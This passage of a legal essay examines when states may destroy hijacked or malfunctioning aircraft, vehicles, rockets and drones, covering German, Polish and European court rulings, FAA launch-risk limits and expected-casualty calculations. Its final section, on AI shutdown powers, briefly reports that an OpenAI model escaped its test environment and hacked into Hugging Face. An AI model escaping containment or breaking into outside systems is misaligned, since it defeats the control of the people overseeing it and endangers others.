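The state could not immediately use this permission. Lepsius wrote that the state may shoot if only terrorists are on board, but Ladiges corrected him, pointing out that the same judgment had barred military weapons and that the police had no fighter aircraft. The bar on military weapons ended in 2012, but parliament has since restored the statutory power only for drones.

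### Hostages in Warsaw and Strasbourg

Article 122a of Poland's aviation law contained a similar clause. It allowed the defence minister to have a civil aircraft destroyed if state security required it and the air defence command found that somebody was using the aircraft unlawfully, in particular for a terrorist attack. The clause did not distinguish between an aircraft carrying only attackers and one full of passengers, nor did it expressly require a danger to anybody's life. In case K 44/07, the Polish Constitutional Tribunal struck it down on 30 September 2008 for violating the right to life and human dignity, among other provisions. The judges followed the German reasoning closely and also objected to the clause's vagueness. The wording was so broad that they could probably have struck it down without deciding whether a narrower law might ever be valid.

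The European Court of Human Rights has approached the question differently because its cases involved rescues that had gone wrong. In October 2002, about 40 armed men and women took more than 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. On the third day, Russian security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation and stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the effects of the gas. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the Court held that the decision to use gas did not violate the right to life. The gas was potentially lethal, but it left the hostages a high chance of survival, which depended on how well the authorities looked after them. Russia lost because it had planned the evacuation and medical care badly and had not investigated properly.

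That judgment roughly indicates how much risk a court may tolerate. About one in seven hostages died, though some of them would have lived if the ambulances and doctors had been ready. The Court also said it might apply its test of absolute necessity less strictly where officials had very little time and hardly any control over the situation.

The European Court of Human Rights found far more to criticise in *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017). In September 2004 attackers held more than 1,100 people in a school in Beslan, and over 330 people died, more than half of them children. The Court accepted that the authorities had reason to use force once explosions in the gymnasium had set off the final battle. But the troops had fired tank guns, grenade launchers and flame-throwers at a building with hostages inside. The Court found that using these indiscriminate weapons was more force than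 was absolutely necessary.

The German and Polish courts considered laws that allowed the state to kill the passengers almost without exception. The European Court asked whether the state had given hostages a fair chance to survive and had then done its best to save them. Both approaches could forbid a missile while permitting a risky rescue. However, it is uncertain how the European Court would rule on a state that shot down a hijacked aircraft to protect people on the ground, because it has never decided such a case.

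### When nobody on board is to blame

The German Court's reasoning about attackers does not apply to a malfunction. Nobody on board has chosen to threaten anyone, and nobody can end the danger by changing their mind. If officials misjudge the machine, they cannot blame the passengers for the mistake. The manufacturer or operator may be at fault, but is not on board. The people inside therefore have the same protection as the hostages on a hijacked aircraft.

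Suppose that a pilotless airliner with 150 passengers stops responding and flies towards a city. Under the 2006 reasoning, the state may not shoot it down, even if it expects 500 deaths on the ground. It may take nearly any other measure, such as having engineers try to take over the controls or clearing the streets beneath the flight path. Because nobody is steering the aircraft towards a crowded target, it is also less likely than a hijacked one to crash at the deadliest place in its path.

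On 14 August 2005, the cabin of Helios Airways Flight 522 failed to pressurise and the pilots lost consciousness. The Boeing 737 flew on by autopilot with 121 people on board. Greek fighter pilots who intercepted it saw the co-pilot slumped over and, later, somebody moving in the cockpit, a flight attendant who had stayed conscious and was trying to regain control. The engines then ran out of fuel and the aircraft crashed into a hillside near Athens, killing everyone on board but nobody on the ground. Shooting it down an hour earlier would have ended any chance of the attendant saving it. His attempt came too late, but it illustrates the German judges' point that somebody on board may make shooting unnecessary.

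The rule is harder to accept if only one person is inside. If a faulty air taxi carrying one sleeping passenger were about to hit a school with 200 children, the German reasoning would forbid the state to shoot it down, because under that reasoning the number of lives saved does not matter. The state could shoot if the passenger had hijacked the taxi to hit the school. Philosophers disagree about whether an innocent person who endangers others loses any protection. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that you may kill a blameless man who is falling towards you if he would otherwise crush you. Michael Otsuka replied in 1994 that killing him is as wrong as killing a bystander, since he has no more control over the danger than a bystander has. The sleeping passenger has an even stronger claim to protection than the falling man, because the man's own body is the danger, while the air taxi would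 do about as much damage empty.

European Union aviation law defines an unmanned aircraft as one that operates without a pilot on board, which would include an air taxi full of passengers. If German courts read the term the same way in the 2026 amendment, it would appear to let soldiers fire at people whom the state may not kill. The courts would almost certainly have to limit the power to aircraft with nobody inside. From the outside, an empty driverless taxi may look the same as one with a child asleep on the back seat, so officials should ask the operator whether anyone is on board before they ask about the fault.

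A driverless bus is a more realistic test, because its passengers would probably survive some ways of stopping it. Suppose a bus with 12 passengers has lost its brakes and is heading for a street market, where it would kill about 15 people. The police could park a heavy lorry across the road, which would give each passenger a 5% chance of dying, or 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 expected deaths on the bus. Forcing the bus off a bridge instead would raise each passenger's chance of dying to 90% and the expected deaths to 10.8.

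Both methods are better than doing nothing if one only counts lives, but under the German reasoning they are very different. By using the lorry, the police expose the passengers to a risk while still trying to keep them alive, so the ordinary proportionality test should apply, and the lorry easily passes it. Forcing the bus off the bridge is close to deliberate killing. The Court did not say how likely death must be before a risky measure becomes a forbidden one, and *Finogenov* only suggests that a high chance of survival is enough. A judge would have to draw a line somewhere between 5% and 90%, and might have to do the same if officials wanted to cut off an AI service that hospital patients depend on. How carefully the police protect the passengers would also matter, so they should have ambulances waiting beside the lorry.

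Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights also restricts a state's use of force that kills to three purposes: defending someone from unlawful violence, making an arrest or preventing an escape, and quelling a riot or insurrection. Stopping a bus whose brakes have failed is not on the list. The drafters did not have such cases in mind, and the European Court would probably excuse a careful attempt to stop the bus, perhaps by treating the case as one about the state's duty to protect everybody involved. But the text gives a government even less support for deliberately killing passengers because of a malfunction than for killing them to stop a hijacker.

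Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) considered how to program a driverless car for cases where it cannot avoid hurting somebody. Its rules, which are not law, prohibit offsetting victims against one another and say that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. But they allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In an interview in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the commission explained that this does not contradict the ruling on aircraft because the state can identify the people on a hijacked aircraft, while a programmer does not know who the victims will be.

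That difference is a fair reason to let a manufacturer program every bus to swerve away from groups. It does not justify the same choice by a police officer looking at one particular bus, because by then the passengers are as identifiable as those on an aircraft. If the state approved code that would drive a full bus off a bridge whenever the crowd ahead outnumbers the passengers, that approval would come close to the statute that the Court struck down, except that nobody would know who the passengers were when the state approved it.

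### The Space Shuttle's crew

Some people do agree to fly in a machine that others may destroy. The Space Shuttle launched with explosive charges on its two solid-fuel boosters and, for many years, on its large external fuel tank. The orbiter carrying the astronauts had none, but they could hardly have survived an explosion of everything attached to it. An Air Force range safety officer on the ground could set off the charges if the Shuttle left its planned path and threatened populated areas. The officer had to send one command to arm the charges and another to fire them. The arming command also turned on a light in front of the commander and pilot.

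About 37 seconds after *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, the range safety officer used the system to destroy its two boosters, which were still flying out of control. The crew compartment had already separated and was falling, so the charges did not cause the astronauts' deaths. No range safety officer ever had to destroy a Shuttle with a living crew aboard.

The astronauts gave real consent, unlike the fictional consent that the German judges rejected. They were trained adults who had volunteered for a dangerous job, knew exactly what the charges were for and could leave. They had accepted the charges as part of a plan to protect people who gained little from the flight and had not agreed to any risk. It would be strange to say that the officer was treating them as mere objects by carrying out a plan they had accepted.

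Even so, consent does not make every killing lawful. Section 216 of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to kill someone at their own request, so a German prosecutor might still object. The Shuttle case is also a poor model for ordinary passengers. An air taxi company could put a forced-termination clause in its terms, but most customers would not read it, and children could not agree to it. A test engineer on an experimental aircraft is much closer to an astronaut. For such flights, a regulator could reasonably require informed consent to a destruct system, as long as nobody has to accept it to get to work.

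### Forbidden but excused

The 2006 judgment left open how a criminal court should treat an official who gives the order anyway. German criminal law distinguishes justification, which makes an act lawful, from excuse, which leaves it unlawful but spares the person blame and punishment.

Section 34 of the German Criminal Code justifies an act if it averts a danger and the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. German lawyers do not weigh lives by number, so most think that saving 500 people does not substantially outweigh killing 150. Section 35 excuses somebody who breaks the law to save themselves, a relative or someone else close to them. It could cover a pilot whose daughter was in the stadium, but not one who wanted to save strangers.

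Many scholars would fill that gap with an unwritten excuse, usually called supra-statutory necessity, for someone who kills a few people because there is no other way to save many more. Soon after the Second World War, German courts considered something like it in trials of doctors who had handed over some psychiatric patients to the Nazi killing programme and claimed that this had saved others. The courts often found these claims false, though a few doctors escaped punishment on this ground. Germany's highest criminal court, the Federal Court of Justice, has not settled when the excuse applies, so a minister who relied on it would be taking a serious risk.

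Unlike a justified act, an excused act is still an unlawful attack, so its victims keep their right of self-defence. Excuses are also personal, so the minister who gives the order and the pilot who fires each need one. A German soldier must not obey an order if doing so would be a crime. When the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, announced in 2007 that he would order a shoot-down in an emergency despite the ruling, the association of fighter crews advised its members to refuse.

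The law can coherently forbid an act and still excuse the person who commits it. Parliament has time to think about many possible cases when it decides what the state may plan to do, while a criminal court judges one person who had a few minutes to make a terrible choice. Judges can believe that the choice was wrong and that few decent people would have chosen otherwise. Dorf on Law's *Defending the Indefensible* (2006) argues that an official in this position should have to face their own conscience, without a statute to point to, because a statute would make the killing seem normal. Pawlik, in *El § 14, párr. 3, de la Ley de Seguridad Aérea*, the Spanish translation of a 2004 article, had similarly seen the Act as the start of an erosion of accepted values.

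But Dorf on Law also claims that the state's duty to protect already gives officials the power to shoot. That goes too far, because the Basic Law requires a statute for any interference with the right to life, and the Court rejected the duty to protect as a ground for shooting. An excuse only affects what happens to a person after they shoot, and does not give them the power to do so.

The arrangement becomes incoherent once officials rely on the excuse in advance. Jung was describing a policy, and a ministry that trained pilots for it would have restored the forbidden power without parliamentary control. Müller is right that the present law leaves officials unsure of their legal position, so they may hesitate when they most need to act. But the state cannot resolve that complaint by promising them an excuse, because an excuse that everyone can count on is in effect a permission.

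A German kidnapping case suggests what might happen instead. In 2002 a senior Frankfurt police officer, Wolfgang Daschner, had a subordinate threaten a suspect with pain to find out where he had hidden an eleven-year-old boy, who was already dead. In 2004 the Frankfurt court held that the threat was neither justified nor excused and convicted both officers, but it imposed only suspended fines. The European Court of Human Rights criticised those fines as almost token in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). That case concerned the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, which allows no exceptions, so it may not apply fully to a shoot-down. Still, it suggests that a state cannot prohibit an act while ensuring that nobody is punished for it.

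Hörnle, by contrast, thinks that a private person who shoots down the aircraft commits a wrong but should be excused, while state officials may lawfully shoot it down to save the greater number because they owe protection to the people below. Her view avoids the oddity of putting officials on trial for doing what many people hope they will do. But it also gives the state a power to kill innocent people that no private person has, which the German Court most wanted to prevent.

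### The audience of *Terror*

Von Schirach's play *Terror*, first performed in 2015, depicts the trial of Major Lars Koch, a fighter pilot who disobeyed orders and shot down a hijacked Lufthansa airliner with 164 people on board. The airliner was heading for a stadium with 70,000 visitors, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Shooting down a hijacked plane to prevent worse*. The audience votes on whether Koch is guilty of murder.

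When German, Austrian and Swiss television showed the film version on 17 October 2016, about 87% of the viewers who voted in Germany and Austria chose to acquit him, as did 84% in Switzerland. Theatre audiences also acquit him on most nights, but only roughly 60% of their votes overall are for acquittal.

These votes are weak evidence of what the law should be. The viewers chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample. They had to answer guilty or not guilty, so they could not say that Koch did wrong but should not go to prison. The author also removed most of the uncertainty that troubled the judges, and set the numbers so far apart that the result doesn't show how viewers would judge a case with 150 passengers and 200 people below. The votes may also depend on who is in the audience or on how the stage and film versions present the case, either of which could explain the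 gap between 60% and 87%.

Acquitting Koch is also compatible with the German ruling. A viewer might want to spare one desperate pilot without wanting a minister to have the power to order future shoot-downs.

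## Weighing the danger to people on the ground

An uncrewed aircraft can still kill people when it falls, and officials who shoot at one partly decide where it comes down. Rocket engineers have weighed this kind of danger for decades, because a rocket that leaves its course is large, fast, full of fuel and usually unable to land. American regulators have turned the engineers' methods into legal limits.

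### The limits for rockets

A private company needs a licence from the FAA to launch a rocket in the United States. The safety limits are in Part 450 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The text as of 13 August 2026, in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, contains these figures:

| What the limit covers | Maximum |
|---|---:|
| Everyone in the public together, per launch | 0.0001 expected casualties |
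| Staff of neighbouring launch sites together | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Any one neighbouring staff member | 1 in 100,000 chance |
| Aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being hit by dangerous debris |

A casualty is somebody who dies or suffers a serious injury. Re-entry from orbit has its own limits, with the same figures.

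The first two limits concern collective risk, while the next two protect individuals. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* uses an earthquake to explain the difference. Collective risk resembles the average number of people the earthquake injures, and individual risk is the likelihood that it injures a person in a given place. A launch could meet the collective limit even if all its danger fell on one isolated farmer. If the farmer's chance of being hurt were 1 in 20,000, the collective risk would be 0.00005, half the maximum, but the farmer's individual risk would be 50 times the limit for one person.

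Part 450 also uses a conditional figure, the number of casualties to expect if a particular failure happens. FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), a guide for licence applicants, calculates it by dividing the expected casualties from a failure by the probability of that failure. Suppose a failure has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening and would injure ten people. It adds 0.0001 to the launch's expected casualties, so a launch with no other dangers would just meet the collective limit. But the conditional figure is ten, which shows that the failure would be a disaster. Under the guide, operators should calculate the conditional figure separately for each type of failure and, normally, for each second of flight.

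A rocket's operator must be able to abort its flight, for instance by destroying the rocket, unless the operator shows that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 conditional expected casualties in uncontrolled areas, or that the rocket has proved reliable enough. If a failure could cause more than 0.01 conditional expected casualties, the abort system must meet the strictest standard; between 0.001 and 0.01, a lower standard applies. Older American rules required a highly reliable system on every guided expendable rocket, whatever lay beneath its path.

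### When a rocket's flight must end

Operators have to set the conditions for an abort before launch. Under section 450.108, the system must end the flight in time to:

- keep the launch within the collective and individual limits
- stop a rocket that can no longer complete a useful mission from adding to the danger in uncontrolled areas
- stop a rocket with abnormal readings from reaching a stretch of flight that exposes many more people
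- prevent more than 0.01 conditional expected casualties from a failure that sends the rocket off course
- act before the rocket's condition disables the abort system itself

An operator can avoid some of these calculations if it keeps all dangerous debris out of uncontrolled areas with a system that meets the strictest standard.

If tracking fails and the rocket might cross a limit, the system must also end the flight, which can mean destroying the rocket. This is much stricter than the sensible approach to a drone that has lost its link, because the drone may fly itself home, while a rocket off course will hit something.

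An abort also drops debris, so operators must design their limits to avoid aborts that would create more collective risk than continuing the flight. The duty to abort to prevent a major accident ends once the rocket can complete a useful mission, no critical event such as a stage separation remains, and an abort would no longer materially reduce the danger. Destroying a rocket that is working well enough near orbit may only scatter debris over another continent.

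For most of the history of spaceflight, a safety officer on the ground tracked the rocket and sent the destruct command by radio, as the officer did after *Challenger* broke up. In February 2017 SpaceX flew a Falcon 9 from Florida with an automatic system in charge, the first such American launch. A computer on board compares the rocket's position and speed with stored limits and fires the destruct charges if the rocket breaches them. It reacts faster than a person and doesn't need a radio link, so it can act even when the rocket is out of range of ground transmitters.

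Before such a flight, engineers and regulators have months to argue about the numbers and decide when the rocket should be destroyed. Nobody makes that decision during the flight. This works well for failures they have foreseen. It is riskier for others, because the computer applies a rule even when it makes no sense in the circumstances.

During the first flight of SpaceX's Starship, on 20 April 2023, several engines failed, and the rocket lost steering and began to tumble over the sea off Texas. The automatic destruct system set off its charges, but the rocket kept tumbling for about 40 seconds before it broke up. At 500 metres per second, a rocket covers 20 km in that time, which could take it from open water to a town. SpaceX strengthened the destruct system, and the FAA required 63 corrective actions in all after the accident. Section 450.108 requires operators to allow for the delay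 before the abort system activates. Starship's delay came after activation, so operators also have to allow for the time between activation and break-up.

### Proposals and policy changes in 2026

The limits have not changed in 2026, but the FAA has proposed new ways of applying them. According to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026), the agency published three proposals on 9 November and will take comments until 9 December. None is in force. A fourth document, effective immediately, corrected errors without changing any obligations.

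One proposal would let operators switch off the ability to abort for a single phase of flight and turn it back on later. Another covers rocket parts that fall uncontrolled from orbit. Operators could show that these parts would break into pieces small enough to make a multiple-casualty accident unlikely, instead of calculating conditional expected casualties.

The third deals with the 0.01 limit for rockets that go off course. Some applicants thought they had to meet it separately for flights that the system aborts and for flights outside the limits of a useful mission. Others counted only one of these. The FAA wants a single average covering both, which can meet the limit even when one group exceeds it. Suppose the system aborts 90% of such flights, at 0.002 casualties each, and the remaining 10% would cause 0.05 each. The average is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0068, which passes, although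 the second group is at five times the limit. The proposal would be more lenient than the two-part reading, but stricter than counting only the aborted flights.

The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* lists five earlier proposals, which are mostly about the licensing process. The department plans a larger overhaul in 2027, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*.

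The FAA has already relaxed a limit on the risk to people in aircraft. *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy* (Head, 2026) reports that the agency used to let no more than 6,412 aircraft a year cross the outer parts of the hazard areas around launches and re-entries. With that cap, it could be 95% confident that falling debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years. A memo of 8 June 2026 removed the cap, but aircraft must still stay out of the most dangerous parts.

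The FAA has also published a notice of waiver on SpaceX's request to set aside the collective limit for near-orbital Starship flights. These flights count as suborbital, so a single limit of 0.0001 covers both launch and re-entry, while an orbital mission gets a separate limit for each.

### The calculation for a runaway drone

Part 450 does not apply to a police officer or a general who has to deal with a runaway drone, but the same arithmetic works. In its simplest form:

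expected casualties = probability of a crash × casualty area × population density

The casualty area is the ground where falling debris would hurt people. *14 CFR Part 420*, the American rules for launch sites, defines it so that everyone unprotected inside counts as a casualty and nobody outside does. The area also accounts for explosions, pieces that skip or bounce, and the size of a person.

Suppose a runaway cargo drone has a casualty area of 100 square metres, or 0.0001 square kilometres. It is crossing farmland with 20 people per square kilometre and will soon reach a suburb with 3,000. If nobody stops it, it has a 20% chance of hitting a crowd and hurting five people, and an 80% chance of falling somewhere in the suburb instead.

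| Choice | Calculation | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---:|
| Shoot it down over the farmland | 0.0001 × 20 | 0.002 |
| Shoot it down over the suburb | 0.0001 × 3,000 | 0.3 |
| Leave it alone | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.3 | 1.24 |
| Wait, with a 90% chance of regaining control | 0.1 × 1.24 | 0.124 |

Over the suburb, waiting is better than shooting as long as the chance of regaining control is above about 76%, which it is here (0.24 × 1.24 is roughly 0.3). Over the farmland, shooting is far better, and the operator would have to be about 99.8% sure of recovering the drone to justify waiting. An operator's assurance that "we nearly always get them back" is therefore a good reason to hold fire over the suburb but not over the farmland. The officer should make the decision before the drone leaves the fields.

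Because the drone has already failed, the conditional figures in Part 450 are the fairest comparison. Shooting it down over the farmland, at 0.002, would be well within the 0.01 that the rules accept for an off-course rocket, while shooting it down over the suburb would be 30 times that limit.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table treats everybody in the suburb as if they were standing outdoors. Jiang and colleagues (2024) give a fuller formula that is common in drone research:

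expected deaths per flight hour = crash rate × population density × (1 − share of people under shelter) × impact area × chance that an impact kills

If 80% of the suburb's residents are under roofs strong enough to protect them, shooting there would cause 0.06 expected casualties instead of 0.3. Leaving the drone alone would cause 1 + 0.8 × 0.06, or about 1.05, assuming that the crowd is still outdoors. Waiting with a 90% chance of recovery would then cause 0.105, so shooting becomes the better choice. Rain could therefore reverse the decision by keeping residents indoors, and so could a successful warning. But if the crowd takes cover too, leaving the drone alone also becomes less dangerous.

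The table also assumes that the shot hits and that the debris has the same casualty area whether the drone breaks up in the air or crashes whole. But a missile may miss, or it may spread the pieces more widely.

### 208 rockets over California

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy lost control of a Hellcat, a wartime fighter it had converted into a target drone, after take-off from Point Mugu on the Californian coast. The drone headed for Los Angeles. Two Air Force F-89 Scorpion jets caught up with it, but their crews held fire until it had passed the city and was over emptier country to the north.

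The crews chose well where to shoot, but their weapons were unsuited to the task. Their automatic aiming system failed and the Air Force had removed the older gunsights, so they aimed by eye. They fired all 208 of their unguided rockets without bringing the drone down. The rockets started brush fires that burned about 1,000 acres and took some 500 firefighters two days to control. Fragments hit homes in Palmdale, and a rocket destroyed a truck shortly after two men had left it, but nobody died. The drone ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert east of the town, where it cut some power cables.

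The rockets probably endangered people more than the drone did, at least once the drone was outside the city. If each explosive rocket threatened 50 square metres and the crashing drone 500, the rockets together threatened 10,400 square metres, about 20 times as much ground as the drone. With 20 people per square kilometre, the expected casualties would be 0.2 from the rockets and 0.01 from the drone.

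The drone might have turned back towards Los Angeles, so there was some reason to fire. With a few thousand people per square kilometre, a crash there could have hurt one or two people on average. But the rockets could reduce that danger only if they were likely to hit, and their designers had meant them to be fired in salvoes at large bombers and expected most to miss. An officer deciding whether to fire over inhabited country has to weigh the danger from missiles that miss as well as from the wreckage of a target that is hit. The crews could also have considered the results of the first salvo before firing a second.

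### The satellite with a tank of hydrazine

USA-193, an American spy satellite, failed soon after its launch in December 2006. By early 2008 it was sinking towards the atmosphere with about 450 kg of hydrazine, a toxic fuel, still in its tank. The satellite could have fallen almost anywhere beneath its orbit. On 20 February (US time), the cruiser USS Lake Erie destroyed it with a missile roughly 250 km above the Pacific.

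SpaceNews reported the official reasons before the shot. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, said that the heat of re-entry would not melt all the hydrazine. He said the tank would break open and the fuel would affect an area about the size of two football fields. James Jeffrey, a presidential adviser, thought the tank was unlikely to land in a populated area but that the risk was enough to concern the president.

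Officials published no estimate of the risk at the time. The Space Review reports that a television programme broadcast one in July from General Henry Obering, the head of US missile defence. He said experts' estimates of the chance of human casualties ranged from 1 in 45 to 1 in 25. The usual American standard for a falling satellite is 1 in 10,000, so the estimated risk was about 220 to 400 times the standard.

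*Computing Probabilities of Different Numbers of Casualties for Reentering Satellites* (Matney, 2008), a NASA memo written that February, gives a method for calculating such odds but does not name USA-193. The method divides the Earth into cells about 4.6 km across at the equator and estimates how likely the satellite is to fall in each one from how long it spends over that latitude. It then calculates the chance that a casualty area placed at random in each cell would contain a given number of people, and adds up the results for all cells. It assumes that nobody is sheltered.

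This gives the probability of hurting at least one person, not the expected number of casualties. Alby's *Re-Entry Risk Formulas* gives both. The expected number is an average, found by multiplying each possible number of casualties by its probability and adding the results, so an accident that hurts 50 people counts 50 times as much as an equally likely one that hurts one person. The difference was probably large here. In 2008 the world had about 13 people per square kilometre, oceans included. The contaminated area, about the size of two American football fields (0.0107 square kilometres), would therefore have held about 0.14 people on average. That is several times the official odds of harming anybody, partly because a tank that landed among people would often have landed among many. The official odds may also have been lower because they included a chance that the tank would burn up.

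Sceptics questioned the odds. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on weapons policy, gives its own estimate and notes that people live in clusters, not spread evenly across a cell. It includes a rough guess that this might cut the chance of exposing anyone by a factor of five or more. Clustering does lower the probability of at least one casualty, but it does not lower expected casualties, because the tank would hurt more people when it did land among them.

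The other, stronger objection is that the tank would have burned up and its fuel dispersed high in the atmosphere. The Space Review's *On the technical study of USA 193's fuel tank reentry* argues this, relying on a NASA study. Oberg (2008), a former Shuttle engineer, replied that the fuel might have settled at the hot front end of the tank, where frozen hydrazine would have absorbed much of the heat, but he admitted that the force turning the tank that way would have been fairly weak.

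His explanation is possible, but it does not show that the tank would probably have survived. Even so, the sceptics would need to be almost certain that it would burn up to put the danger below the usual standard. At the rough average of 0.14 casualties if the tank reached the ground, even a 1% chance of its doing so would mean 0.0014 expected casualties, 14 times the standard.

The objection to the operation's cost is stronger. A commentary in The Space Review puts that cost at $50 million and argues that officials should have released the odds before spending it. Even if the tank was certain to survive, dividing $50 million by the 0.14 expected casualties gives about $360 million for each casualty avoided. That year, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $5.8 million when it assessed safety rules. If the tank had a one-in-ten chance of surviving, the cost per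 casualty avoided rises to $3.6 billion.

An officer involved in the operation rejected such comparisons, saying in Defense Daily's *U.S. Satellite Shootdown May Weaken Americans’ Moral Standing To Oppose Other Nations* that any chance of endangering people made the shot a moral imperative. That rule is unworkable, because almost every way of stopping a machine also has some chance of endangering people, and the money spent on stopping it could save more lives elsewhere.

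Casualty figures also leave out the diplomatic effects. Forden (2008), in *4 Questions from Geoff Forden*, pointed out that China and Russia already suspected a disguised weapons test, and thought that more openness could limit the diplomatic damage. Unlike the crews over California, the government had weeks to prepare, so it could have published its calculation before the operation.

### Waiting for open water

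Waiting was much easier to justify for the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. It entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January. China said it was a civilian weather airship blown off course, while the United States said it was there to spy. On 1 February President Joe Biden authorised the military to shoot it down as soon as they could without undue risk to people underneath. The balloon was then over Montana, one of the most sparsely populated states, but commanders still advised against shooting it down there.

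The balloon was about 200 feet tall and carried equipment that was the size of a small airliner and weighed around a tonne. If its debris had a casualty area of 10,000 square metres, shooting it down over Montana, which has about three people per square kilometre, would have caused 0.03 expected casualties, three times the conditional limit for an off-course rocket. On 4 February an F-22 shot the balloon down about six nautical miles off South Carolina, after the authorities closed the airspace nearby. The debris spread over some seven miles of shallow sea, and nobody was hurt.

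Waiting added very little to expected casualties because the balloon flew far above airliners and showed no sign of coming down. Critics in Congress reasonably objected that it had spent days over military bases. The Pentagon said in June that it did not think the balloon had collected intelligence while crossing the country, partly because of American countermeasures, but officials could not have been certain of that in February. They had to compare a small danger to people in Montana with a possible loss of secrets, which can't be measured in casualties.

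The military took the same care with three smaller objects that it shot down over the following days. The first missile fired at one of them, over Lake Huron on 12 February, missed and fell into the lake without harming anyone. Over a city, the stray missile might have done more harm than the object, which Biden later said was probably harmless.

### Moving the danger to other people

In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court briefly noted that even where the state may shoot down an aircraft, falling debris could kill people or affect highly dangerous facilities on the ground. The state must protect those people too, so the minister must consider them before giving the order. The court heard evidence that nobody should shoot where debris is certain to injure or kill people in a densely populated area.

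The judges reported that view without clearly making it a rule, and certainty is a very high threshold. Shooting down the cargo drone over the suburb would hurt 0.3 people on average. That is a serious risk, but it is far from certain that anyone would be hurt. The Court left such cases to their individual circumstances, which are weighed in the last step of the proportionality test. An estimate of expected casualties is useful evidence at that step.

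The moral difficulty is that people on the ground are as innocent as the passengers whom the state may not kill. If the officer shoots the drone down over the farmland, it could hit farm workers it would otherwise have flown past. One could describe this as using a few people to protect many.

The comparison with passengers is weaker than it seems, because the risk to each person is so different. Nearly all the passengers in an airliner die if a missile hits it. If debris could land anywhere within ten square kilometres, anyone standing outdoors there has a chance of being hurt of 0.0001 ÷ 10, or 1 in 100,000. With 200 people in the farmland zone and 30,000 in the suburban one, the expected casualties are 0.002 and 0.3. But each farm worker faces the same risk as each suburban resident would have faced. The officer is treating the workers no worse than anybody else, and has chosen the fields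 because fewer people there share the danger.

People on the ground, unlike passengers, may be able to take cover, and the state does not know in advance which of them the debris will hit.

These differences disappear if the danger is concentrated enough. Suppose a drone will kill six people in a crowd unless it is steered into a farmhouse, where it would almost certainly kill a sleeping family of four. The calculation favours steering it into the farmhouse. Morally, though, this is close to shooting down an occupied aircraft, and the German judges' reasoning would probably forbid it. The family's deaths would not be a means of stopping the drone, but critics of the Court say the same about the passengers' deaths. Part 450 similarly limits individual as well as collective risk. An operator must include abort debris in both calculations, so it may not protect a city by exposing one household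 to a large risk.

An officer cannot be expected to keep a stranger's risk below one in a million in an emergency. In the drone example above, the risk is ten times that even over the fields. A more realistic rule would be to minimise expected casualties as long as no identifiable person faces a high chance of death. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as high, as with the driverless bus.

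Always bringing machines down over thinly populated land may also be unfair, because the same rural communities would bear the risk each time, often from deliveries that mainly benefit people in cities. A single order is easy to justify to those residents, but a permanent flight corridor, chosen because an accident there would hurt fewer people, needs a better justification, and the residents should have a say before the flights begin.

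### What the average leaves out

A choice that will certainly hurt one person has the same expected casualties as one with a 1% chance of hurting a hundred. Many people would consider the second worse, since a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community. Others would treat them as equal because every victim counts the same. Part 450 partly reflects the first view, since its conditional limits apply to rare disasters even when expected casualties are low. An officer with little time can also consider the worst plausible result alongside the expected casualties.

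A casualty count also gives a death the same weight as a broken leg that needs surgery, if both meet the definition. It leaves out burned land and cut power lines unless someone works out whom they will hurt. At Palmdale the fires did more damage than the falling metal. The FAA's guide tells operators to include people hurt by secondary effects such as ground fires and exploding storage tanks. Part 450 separately limits the chance of disabling critical assets, normally to 1 in 1,000 for each asset. The German court's remark about dangerous facilities has the same purpose, since a drone that falls on an unstaffed chemical store may poison a town without hitting anyone.

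A limit on the risk from each event does not limit the total risk either. Head reports that Elon Musk hopes for as many as 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030. If each launch reached the legal limit of 0.0001 expected casualties, together they would cause one expected casualty a year. An agency that brings down drones every week should likewise add up the expected casualties at the end of the year.

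The numbers can also seem more exact than they are. The FAA's guide calls for applicants to simulate at least 300 failures of each type in each interval, and to be 75% confident that they meet the conditional limit. A sheriff with six minutes cannot do a comparable analysis, but a county can prepare a map beforehand that shows where people live, work and gather at different times of day, with rough casualty areas for the drones that commonly fly there. The sheriff would then mainly have to ask the operator how likely the drone is to respond before it crosses the last open fields.

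## Who may order an AI model shut down

The rocket rules have no counterpart for AI models. No American statute sets out how dangerous a model must become before an official may issue a shutdown order, a binding instruction from a public authority to stop an AI model or the computers that run it. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless sent the AI company Anthropic an order, apparently under an export law, that led it to withdraw two models worldwide for 18 days. Six weeks after the order, two members of Congress proposed a power specifically for shutting down AI models.

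Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The laws and proposals of 2026 differ widely on these questions.

### Which companies and models the American bill covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), they cited two recent events. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Commerce Department had had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

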